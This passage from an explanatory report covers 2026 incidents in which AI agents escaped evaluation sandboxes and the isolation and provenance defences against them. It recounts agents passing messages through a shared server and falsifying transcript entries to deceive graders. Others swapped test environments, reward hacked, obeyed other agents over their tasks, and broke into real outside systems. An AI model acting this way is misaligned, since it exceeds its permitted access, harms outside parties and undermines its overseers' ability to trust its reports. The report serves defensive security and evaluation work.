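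n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. With 100 attempts and a correlation of just 0.1, that is 100 / 10.9, or about nine. An evaluator who assumed independence would report a margin of error less than a third of the correct size. Nobody has published the correlation for OpenAI's tests, so this example shows only how sensitive an average can be.

Messages could also lower scores. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others. For example, an agent might disable the program it was supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. A failure after such an experiment is weak evidence that the agent couldn't have solved its task.

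### Goals that came from other agents

An agent should take its goal from the developer's instructions, but many took goals from the message board. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work from that agent, directly or through other agents.

OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent wrote in its reasoning that this was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. This closely resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another of OpenAI's own agents.

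Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes several that recognised the activity as unethical, and it argues that some ethical limits survived. METR's figures suggest such refusals were uncommon. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the intrusion began, more than 90% quickly joined it. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none did.

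The board also had no reliable way to show who had written a message. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 of them posted keys that others could use to check their signatures. But METR found at least one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

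### Altered records and a substituted test environment

Trace review, one of the remedies for leaks in BrowseComp, works only if the trace is accurate. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. A transcript might show an agent running one command when its computer had run another. The agents were preparing to make an answer obtained by cheating look legitimate to the grader.

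All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests. The reviewers saw no agent use the method to fake a complete solution, but they could have missed a more careful attempt. They also found no agent that had successfully edited earlier entries, although many tried.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The two organisations may mean different logs, or OpenAI may mean only attempts to edit past entries. Either way, a reviewer who read only the commands and results in those transcripts would sometimes have been misled about what happened.

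The agents were much more open in their written reasoning, where they often described their plans to deceive the grader. This helped the reviewers find the falsified entries, but it is a fragile safeguard because it works only while agents write down what they intend to do.

Agents also tampered with test material. Beginning on July 9, one agent replaced the server's stored copy of a trusted test environment with a version it controlled. Any later run that requested the original could have received the substitute, which would have made the agent's task easy. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any run had used it. If one had, its score would have been for a different task than the evaluators had chosen, even if the agent taking the test had done nothing wrong.

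### A model trained while the channel was open

OpenAI attributes most of the July activity to an internal research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI trained this model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available, so they may have affected the model's weights as well as its test scores.

Under the GRPO formula, shared answers can shift reinforcement from solving a task to copying. If eight agents attempt the same task separately and only one solves it, the successful attempt has an advantage of +2.65. If three others copy its answer from a server, half the group passes and each pass has an advantage of +1.00, so copying receives three times as much total reinforcement as solving. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used this algorithm or how often agents in the same group shared answers, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

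OpenAI did find that training had rewarded other unintended methods. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the code into its submission and received a positive reward. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during that run, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

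The server was probably not the only cause. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it believes the models extended this behavior to unapproved channels. Some of its other models also learned to use improvised channels during training, though rarely. Measuring the server's contribution would require training a comparable model without access to it, and neither OpenAI nor METR reports such an experiment.

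Clearing the notes on July 6 could not undo what the model had already learned. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Files could also remain after a run ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19 a different internal model, in a separate test, used material left by earlier agents to create a new administrator credential.

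### Outside the run, inside the company

The writers in this incident were outside the episode they affected but inside the company, so they were not outsiders in the usual sense. This made little difference to the agent reading a message, because the message didn't come from the people who had set its task, and it could change what the agent did next.

The incident included contamination and reward hacking as well as tampering. The file left on May 8 was contamination, because the agent created it by accident, much as other agents had created query pages on shopping sites. Using someone else's answer to pass a test is reward hacking. Replacing a stored test environment is tampering, because the agent did it deliberately and without authorisation. The May 12 note is harder to classify. The agent that wrote it was trying to influence other agents in order to get a file, but nothing suggests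 that it meant to corrupt their results.

Checks on outsiders would not have prevented any of this. Even if a developer vetted every supplier, verified every package and blocked every suspicious website, its agents could still pass messages through a server they all used.

An outside attacker could also exploit a channel like this one. Agents acted on messages without knowing who had sent them, so an attacker who gained access to the server could have posted their own instructions. Some agents also exchanged files through services outside OpenAI, where an outsider might have been able to interfere. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that anyone attacked the agents in either way.

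### Warning signs

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

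The outage on July 4 was the clearest warning, because it led staff to discover that agents had taken control of the server. But the leaders handling the response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, even though colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. They treated the incident as a security breach to repair, and tests resumed two days after they opened the investigation. Someone who knew about the earlier sightings would probably have asked whether agents could still communicate through the rebuilt server.

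OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its public summary, published the same day, says they "should have". "Should have" is fairer, because staff had identified the message board in June.

Automated monitoring might also have helped. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

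OpenAI learned of its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to the agents, and they linked them to Hugging Face the next day.

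### How far the independent review reached

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. They also couldn't query the research model because OpenAI had locked down access to it.

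Within those limits, the reviewers' data was fairly complete by the end. Their first set of about 285 transcripts contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. After they pointed out that much was missing, OpenAI supplied a larger set. They estimate that the final collection covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the main board. To check this, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent behind each one. They succeeded for 99, but for six of those they couldn't find the exact action that produced the message.

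The analysis is less certain because the reviewers delegated most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. The reviewers caught the model making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Claims about what the agents were trying to achieve depend more on the model's judgement than simple counts, such as the number of messages.

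The public evidence is much stronger for July than for the months before it, because METR's reviewers examined the July messages and transcripts themselves. The account of the first notes in May, and of what the research model learned while the channel was open, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

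## Isolation: separating environments from the internet and from each other

Isolation protects an environment by removing channels into it, which leaves fewer to check. Blocking web access keeps an agent from reading a planted page, and blocking writes to a shared server keeps it from leaving instructions there for later agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet and one another from containers that were supposed to be isolated. In that case and several others from the same year, agents got out mainly through connections that the developer had permitted or didn't know about.

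### What each layer prevents

A *container* gives a program its own files and its own view of the computer, but it shares the core of the operating system with every other container on the machine. A flaw in that core can let a program reach other containers. A *virtual machine* runs a complete operating system on simulated hardware, which leaves much less shared code to attack. Both protect other runs from an agent, or from a malicious package that the agent installs, but neither protects the agent from a tampered web page that it is allowed to open.

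*Network rules that deny by default* block every connection except those on an approved list. They keep out planted pages that nobody has discovered yet, which a blocklist can't do. They also stop malware from sending out stolen passwords or fetching more software, as the LiteLLM malware did. The rules have to cover indirect routes too, because a sandbox that can reach a server with internet access may have a way out through that server.

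According to OpenAI's incident report, two agents at the company separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes on July 9. One then tried to reach the internet, but the company's network controls blocked it. The agent got out by exploiting Artifactory, the package server, which those controls allowed it to contact.

A *read-only package mirror* lets sandboxes download software but not upload files, create folders or change settings. This removes the simplest way for one run to leave something for another. A mirror that fetches a package the first time a sandbox requests it isn't fully read-only, because the request changes what the mirror holds. Staff can avoid this by filling the mirror beforehand.

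*Separate credentials for each run* limit what an agent can do with its access and let investigators see which run made a request. A good credential permits only downloads and expires when the run ends. On June 26, agents used OpenAI's shared credential and a flaw in Artifactory to become administrators. Separate credentials might not have prevented this, since the flaw could have worked with any of them, but staff could have traced the misuse to particular runs much more easily.

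A developer also can't limit credentials that other people have leaked. On May 26, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed online. They used these tokens through OpenAI's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face, and then built a small program there that could relay web traffic.

A *fresh copy of the environment for each episode* removes whatever the last attempt left behind, such as the version history that gave Claude an unfair advantage. The stored original also needs protection, because a single change to it affects every later copy. One of OpenAI's agents attempted such a change when it replaced a trusted test environment.

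To keep the grader out of an agent's reach, developers can put the tests, expected answers and scoring program on a different machine, which receives the agent's work only after the agent has stopped. An agent that successfully tampers with the grader can choose its own reward. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to insert malicious code into the evaluator's container and to print output that would mislead the grader.

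OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls. If two layers each fail in one run out of a hundred and their failures are unrelated, both fail in one run out of 10,000, which still means about three escapes in 30,000 runs. If both layers depend on the same package server, a single flaw in that server can defeat both. Once agents can exchange messages, an agent that escapes can also tell all the others how to do it.

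### A coding test with twenty libraries

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a Python project that needs twenty libraries. Installing them is part of the task, and nothing in it requires the web. A *control program* runs outside the sandbox, asks the model for each action and passes the resulting command in. Five connections remain:

| Connection | Why the test needs it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Control program to sandbox | Delivers commands and collects results | The sandbox can't open this connection itself |
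| Control program to model | Gets the agent's next action | No web search or fetching of remote files; the access key stays outside the sandbox |
| Sandbox to package mirror | Lets the agent install libraries | Downloads only, from a fixed list, with a credential for this run |
| Control program to test machine | Delivers the finished fix | Opens after the agent stops; carries only the changed source files |
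| Control program to log store | Saves the trace | Accepts new entries but no edits; the sandbox has no access |

The network rules block everything else, including the services that cloud computers often provide by default for looking up website addresses and handing out cloud credentials. The sandbox needs neither service, because the mirror has a fixed address.

The fixed list has to include the twenty libraries' own dependencies, which a lock file records, and exclude later releases of the project under repair, since those may contain the fix.

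If a test doesn't measure package installation, the developer can preinstall the libraries in the container image and remove the mirror connection. This seems the better choice for most coding tests because it makes them safer and faster.

If one of the libraries was already malicious when staff copied it to the mirror, like the March releases of LiteLLM, the malware would run in the sandbox. It would find only a download credential that was about to expire, and it could not send that credential anywhere. The sandbox would be deleted at the end of the run, but the next run would install the same malware.

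The grader is harder to protect. The test machine has to run the repaired code, which needs the same libraries, so a malicious library could make a failing test look like a pass. If the project takes inputs and returns outputs, the developer can compare the outputs with the right answers on a third machine that never runs the libraries, but many tests can't work that way. Isolation also can't establish that a library was sound to begin with; package signatures and other checks on origin are meant to do that.

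### An offline sandbox that could reach the web

The connection to the model, which looks like the least dangerous of the five, gave an agent web access in an experiment by Prime Intellect, the start-up that runs an open hub for environments. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape*, published in August 2026, describes a task that was meant to be impossible. The agent had to find a code word in a software project after the researchers had removed the version that contained it and turned off web access. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Kimi K3 at different levels of reasoning effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro submitted the right word once, at the highest level.

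In many evaluation set-ups, the program that runs the agent sits inside the sandbox and contacts the model's server from there. That server is on the internet, and it can search the web and open remote files because these features are useful to ordinary customers. The agent wrote its own requests to the server and, through them, found a public copy of the project and read the word. The sandbox had blocked all the agent's attempts to contact outside sites directly, as its designers intended.

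Prime Intellect found no sign that the models had accessed anything beyond the public resources in the experiment. It doesn't report how many runs it made, so the single success doesn't show how often agents would find this route. The underlying design is common, though. Meridian Labs released similar fixes for Inspect, another evaluation framework, and Prime Intellect warned METR and the UK AI Security Institute before publishing.

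Prime Intellect's fix also applies the sandbox's list of permitted sites to requests that go through the model's server. Developers who run open models on their own machines have a related problem, because several popular programs for serving models can also fetch remote files. An agent might use this feature to reach a company's internal services. Two of these programs, TensorRT LLM and NVIDIA Dynamo, now turn this feature off by default. SGLang and vLLM offer a list of permitted sites, which helps only if the operator sets it up.

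The main risk is that an evaluator who wrongly thinks a test ran offline will see little reason to search the traces for leaked answers or planted pages, although both could have come in through the model's server.

### Internet access that nobody had checked

Anthropic had a simpler problem, because some of its test machines were connected to the internet without its knowledge. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations:

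- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the fictional target had the same name as its website. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, and continued after recognising that the company was real.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole and used.
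- In one run, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

All six runs used environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the environment's setup, and neither noticed the open internet connection until late July, although the earliest incidents date from April.

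OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing environment gave one of OpenAI's models internet access too. The model appeared to exploit a basic weakness in a real website, and it operated the site with credentials it had found. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards. A supplier's mistake can affect several AI companies at once, so each customer would do well to run its own tests of the isolation instead of relying on the supplier's description.

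Such a test can be simple. A short program that tried to contact an outside address from each test machine would have revealed the open connection before the first run. A reviewer who instead read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of finding any of the six runs. Anthropic agrees that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped, as would monitoring the logs during the tests.

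The statement in the prompt probably made the failure worse. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that PyPI was part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope.

OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its coding product. This set-up can't replace a closed connection, because developers test models partly to learn what they do when instructions fail, and because better instructions wouldn't stop a tampered page from reaching an agent.

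The PyPI incident also shows that the threat, which usually comes from outside a test environment, can come from inside one. For an hour, malware from one AI company's safety evaluation was on a registry that other developers use. If another company's agent had installed the package in that hour, it would have been working in a tampered environment.

### Web access that was supposed to be read-only

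Some tasks need the web, and developers may try to give agents read-only access to it. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents found that they could write to DSEWiki, an obscure German programming wiki, even though their environment was meant to allow only reading. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits across the sites they examined. Agents kept posting after DSEWiki's administrator began deleting their pages. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that the agents used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

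Read-only access is difficult to enforce from the agent's side of the connection. A filter can block the kinds of request that normally change a site, but the site may still change in response to requests the filter allows. For example, shopping sites created permanent pages from Anthropic's search queries, even though the requests were ordinary searches.

Similar agents may have caused a larger disturbance at RubyGems, the public package registry for the Ruby programming language. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reports that the maintainers counted more than 500 junk packages, some carrying exploits, when they suspended new registrations on May 12. The suspension lasted four days. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, put the number of packages from May 11 and 12 at over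 2,000 and attribute them to agents inside OpenAI.

Many packages took advantage of RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby software. The agents made the site run code that fetched public pages from UK local government websites, in effect using it as a web browser. Kitts and colleagues say the agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' keys, but don't know whether the attempts succeeded.

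The attribution rests on public evidence, since the researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, but anyone could have put it there. The resemblance to the wiki agents is stronger evidence. Willison (2026) also finds it the most convincing in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a commentary with the same title as the report. A page-fetching service that the wiki agents used heavily is mentioned in 1,397 packages. In June, agents uploaded another 83 packages and looked for 49 of the same files as the wiki agents.

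That last match doesn't apply to the uploads that led RubyGems to suspend registrations, because the agents in May were looking for different files, though of a similar kind. Still, the earliest wiki edit the researchers found dates from May 11, the day the mass uploads began, so an impostor would have had almost no time to study and copy the wiki agents' habits. OpenAI's involvement seems likely. The company was still investigating the report in mid-September (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*).

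Both registry incidents support the use of an internal mirror. If a sandbox can contact a public registry to download a library, it may also be able to publish one there. A sandbox that can reach only a read-only mirror can't do this.

### OpenAI's changes after July

OpenAI's response on July 20 was much stronger than its repair of the package server two weeks earlier. The company removed Artifactory from the container service, required every run there to use a small virtual machine, and at first blocked all outbound connections. It also blocked ExploitGym from running.

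OpenAI's plan of action describes longer-term measures under headings that read "Changes made", but the text shows that many were unfinished.

| Area | In use | Being introduced or developed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | Restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach |
| Network | High-risk runs can get web content only from a cache; separate controls on the sandbox and on the surrounding group of machines | Limiting all research machines to a list of approved destinations |
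| Security testing | First assessments by existing security teams | Regular attacks on the research systems by OpenAI's own models |
| Monitoring | Automated review of models' reasoning in training and testing; staff on call at all hours | More sensors and tripwires; tools to stop a whole type of evaluation; automatic shutdown if nobody responds |

The plan treats every service a sandbox can reach as part of the boundary, which is the right lesson from Artifactory. The web cache deserves the closest attention, because it is a shared service like Artifactory and agents had already used it in May to write to Hugging Face. It would be much safer if it served only stored pages, but OpenAI still allows, case by case, some research runs to fetch live pages through it.

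OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule may matter as much as the technical changes. Under it, on-call staff should have paused the ExploitGym test that they allowed to continue after the June 27 alert, if someone had rated that alert as severe.

These descriptions come from OpenAI itself, and the outside review of the incident did not assess them.

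### What closed environments lose

The main objection to isolation is that agents will eventually work on the open internet. A programmer with a difficult bug searches for the error message and reads discussions of it. If an agent never does this in training, it may be less useful afterwards, and a closed test may underestimate what it can do. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

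Isolation can also lead agents to learn bad habits. The message board at OpenAI grew out of training tasks that were impossible because web access was blocked. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks but, at the scale of its training, finds it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable.

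Closing an environment's connections can make some tasks impossible, so developers should check the tasks after closing the connections rather than leave them open. If a task comes with a reference solution, the developer can run the solution inside the closed environment and discard the task if it fails. That wouldn't catch every impossible task, but it should catch those that depend on a missing file or a blocked site.

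The results of *DR Tulu 2* suggest that recorded websites answer much of the objection for tasks that only involve searching and reading. But a recording can't respond when an agent places an order or edits a document.

*Simulated services* can respond, but faithful copies of complex products are expensive. A simulation's quirks can also shape an agent's habits, as the search snippets in *Qwen-AgentWorld* did, and a careless simulation could do this by accident.

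In cybersecurity tests, an agent that has met hundreds of convincing simulated targets may reasonably guess that the next one is also fake. Anthropic notes that test networks often include realistic details, so a realistic appearance isn't clear evidence that a target is real. The agent's own caution is therefore less likely to help if the network boundary fails, which makes a reliable boundary more important when tests use simulations.

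*Tiered access* gives each task only the connections it needs. Mathematics and most bug fixes need none, and research tasks can usually use recorded pages. The developer can then reserve the live web for a small number of closely watched runs. OpenAI takes this approach by approving live fetching case by case. Its weakness, as the wiki edits show, is that each tier is only as safe as the controls that enforce it.

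Internet access can also be unsafe when it is granted deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had intentionally given internet access to the model, which was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

Tests that remove those safeguards to learn what a model can do belong in the most isolated tier. Tests of everyday usefulness can run on the live web with the safeguards on, because they measure the product that customers will use. For most training, the realism lost through isolation looks small compared with the risk of connecting to the internet. The choice is harder for dangerous abilities that appear only on the real internet, such as finding and using strangers' leaked credentials. An evaluator can plant fake credentials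 in a simulated network, but the result may understate what the agent could find outside.

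## Provenance: checking where packages, tasks and data came from

A closed sandbox still runs whatever files the developer puts into it, including a library that someone tampered with before it reached the internal mirror. *Provenance* is checkable evidence of where a file came from, who made it and whether it has changed. Programmers already produce it for many software packages, and AI developers can use the same tools for container images, tasks, graders and datasets. The tools are good at catching files that changed after someone approved them, but much weaker against files that were harmful from the start. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid provenance.

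### From a hash to a build attestation

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and no one knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. A developer who records a grader's hash can compute it again later to check whether anyone has edited the grader since.

A project can use a lock file to check every library it downloads, if the lock file records each download's hash as well as the exact version number. PyPI warns that a common shortcut, the command "pip freeze", records only the versions. Python's standard installer, pip, has an experimental command for writing lock files.

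Locking library versions matters because a review covers only the files that exist at the time. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep researchers in which a script named a library without fixing its version. Reviewers could find nothing wrong because the library was harmless or didn't exist yet. If the author later published a malicious version, the unchanged script would install it. A buyer who reviews a grader therefore also has to lock the versions of the libraries it uses.

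A hash can verify a file only if the person checking it knows the correct value. A *digital signature* ties the hash to a producer, who computes it from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this file. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) points out that this works even after the file has passed through mirrors or an offline transfer, so signatures suit sandboxes that can get packages only in those ways.

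Attackers can steal permanent secret keys, so newer systems avoid them. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, issues a short-lived certificate that names the automated process requesting it, and records the signature in a public log. *Trusted publishing* applies the same idea to uploads. A project registers its automated release process with PyPI, and that process gets a short-lived token instead of a permanent one like that stolen from LiteLLM. PyPI introduced the method in 2023, and npm, RubyGems and the Rust registry crates.io have since adopted it, according to EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026).

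A *build attestation* is a signed statement of which source code and which system produced a file. ONNX, a library for moving AI models between programs, publishes attestations confirming that its own build system made each file and that nobody has modified the file since. Users need a separate tool to check these attestations. Python's new lock file format can record who published each file. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that if the publisher's entry disappears from an updated lock file, the reviewer should suspect a problem.

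The share of software with attestations depends on whether one counts uploads or packages. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the year's uploads had an attestation, but Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found them on the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across four registries. Busy projects upload more often and seem more likely to use attestations. Most of the few popular libraries a project installs may have attestations, while many of its indirect dependencies have none.

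### What the SLSA levels promise

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification that ranks build systems:

- *Level 1:* the build produces a record of how it made the package. The record needs no signature, so it can catch mistakes but not a determined attacker.
- *Level 2:* a hosted service, not someone's own computer, builds the package and signs the record.
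- *Level 3:* the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach.

The difference between Levels 2 and 3 was decisive in the May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attackers ran code in TanStack's automated build system and planted files in a cache that the release process later reused. This let them take over the release process's temporary identity and publish malware in 42 packages. The attestations for these packages correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

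Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* repeats a security company's statement that the malicious packages had Level 3 attestations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) disputes this because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending Level 3, their highest level, but they are right that it forbids one build from planting files in another build's cache. OpenAI's package server had a similar weakness, because one run could write what another would read.

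A much simpler check, an alert for packages published by failed runs, could also have exposed the attack within minutes, because both release runs that published the malware ended in failure.

A package's level doesn't cover its dependencies. A Level 3 library can depend on a dozen others that have no provenance, so a developer has to check each one separately.

### Models, datasets and images

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing AI models of any format or size. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. The OpenSSF has worked with Google's model hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

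A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) finds that publishers often sign a model's weights but not the templates that wrap a user's prompt, so an attacker can change the model's behaviour without touching a signed file. Signing the whole bundle, and checking the signature whenever the model runs, prevents the attack. Compression creates another gap, because many people run a compressed copy of a model and the signature on the original doesn't match it (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026).

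Suppliers can sign a set of recorded traces in the same way. However, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is not yet an efficient way to bind evidence about training data to the resulting model. Signing both a dataset and a model therefore doesn't prove that the model was trained on that dataset.

Container images usually have a name and a label such as "latest". Whoever controls the image can move the label to different contents, much as the attackers did with Trivy's labels. A *digest* is the hash of an image, so a developer who requests an image by digest gets exactly that image or an error.

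A *bill of materials* lists everything that went into a product. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) explains that for AI systems, the list covers datasets, models and training processes as well as software. CycloneDX, a standard format for such lists, now has a version for machine learning, and Chu has released one for agents. But the information needed to fill in these formats is often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% named a training dataset and 29.6% named the model they were built on.

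### One environment from supplier to training run

Suppose a developer buys a set of coding tasks. The delivery consists of a container image, the task texts, the tests that serve as the grader, and the harness through which the model acts. Each step on the way to training needs its own check:

| Step | Check | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier installs libraries | Lock file with hashes; attestations compared with each project's usual publisher | A replaced file, or an upload from outside the project's normal process |
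| Supplier builds the image | Attestation from an isolated build service | An image that doesn't come from the supplier's own source code |
| Supplier delivers the environment | Supplier's signature on one list of hashes for the image, tasks, grader and harness | A file that someone swapped on the way |
| Developer approves it | Developer's signature on the list it reviewed | A later version that nobody reviewed |
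| Internal server stores it | New hashes compared with the approved list | Changes on the server, like an OpenAI agent's replacement of a test environment |
| Training starts | The same comparison again, with the run stopping at any difference | Changes made since storage |
| Training ends | The approved list saved with the model's records | Nothing by itself, but it shows which models used the environment |

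Approval is the step most likely to fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that graders go through many rounds of revision. Each revision changes the list, so a busy team may start approving new versions without reading them. The hashes can reduce the work by showing which files have changed, so reviewers need to read only those.

The last row may be the most valuable, because buyers reuse environments for several generations of a model and a developer who finds a poisoned task needs to know which models trained on it. None of the accounts of the environment trade cited here describes a company that runs the whole chain.

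### Valid evidence for a harmful file

Every check in the table can pass even if the environment is harmful. A developer who created a lock file during the two and a half hours when the March versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI would have locked in the malware and its hash.

A signature made with a stolen credential is still valid, but weaker provenance evidence than in a project's earlier releases can be a sign of theft. Since November 2025, pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, has offered a setting that refuses releases with weaker evidence. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested this rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials. It flagged 17. It missed LiteLLM, which had no earlier attestations to compare with. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by using the access they already had to add evidence of their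 own.

The rule should have more to compare as more projects publish attestations, but only 17.5% of 1,654 attacked npm packages had any earlier evidence. The same records include 119 malicious versions that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishing. The rule can't flag those versions, and it could not have flagged LiteLLM's October release for missing evidence if that release carried the project's usual attestation.

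The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing. Fourteen of these failures came from version 6.3.1 of the semver library, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for people still using an older series.

Provenance can also help after an attack. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that investigators used Ultralytics' attestations to audit the 2024 attack on the project. Two malicious versions had come through the project's own release process, and the attackers had uploaded two more with an old token that nobody had revoked, so fixing only one route would have left the other open.

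Someone who distrusts the original build can rebuild the package from its source code and compare the results. Solarin and colleagues tried this automatically on 34,005 packages. The table covers those without attestations, and its last column is the product of the other two.

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matched overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
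| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The team counted a rebuilt package as a match if it differed from the published one only in harmless details such as timestamps or documentation. Even so, most PyPI packages did not match, and the sample excluded packages with no public source code to rebuild from. A mismatch is poor evidence of tampering. In a sample that the team examined closely, 61% of the causes were different versions of build tools, or files that the project's own release process had changed or generated. Compiled code matched far less often than plain Python, which is a problem for AI developers because many machine-learning libraries contain compiled code.

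Provenance also can't establish that a grader is correct. A supplier can hash, sign and attest a grader that accepts wrong answers, and the error won't show up in the training log either. The 200 poisoned tasks from Guo and colleagues' experiment would pass every check in the table if a dishonest supplier signed them. The SLSA specification explicitly excludes producers who make malicious software on purpose. The signature would at least identify the supplier, and the hash would let a second reviewer confirm they are examining the same grader.

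### Waiting before installing a new release

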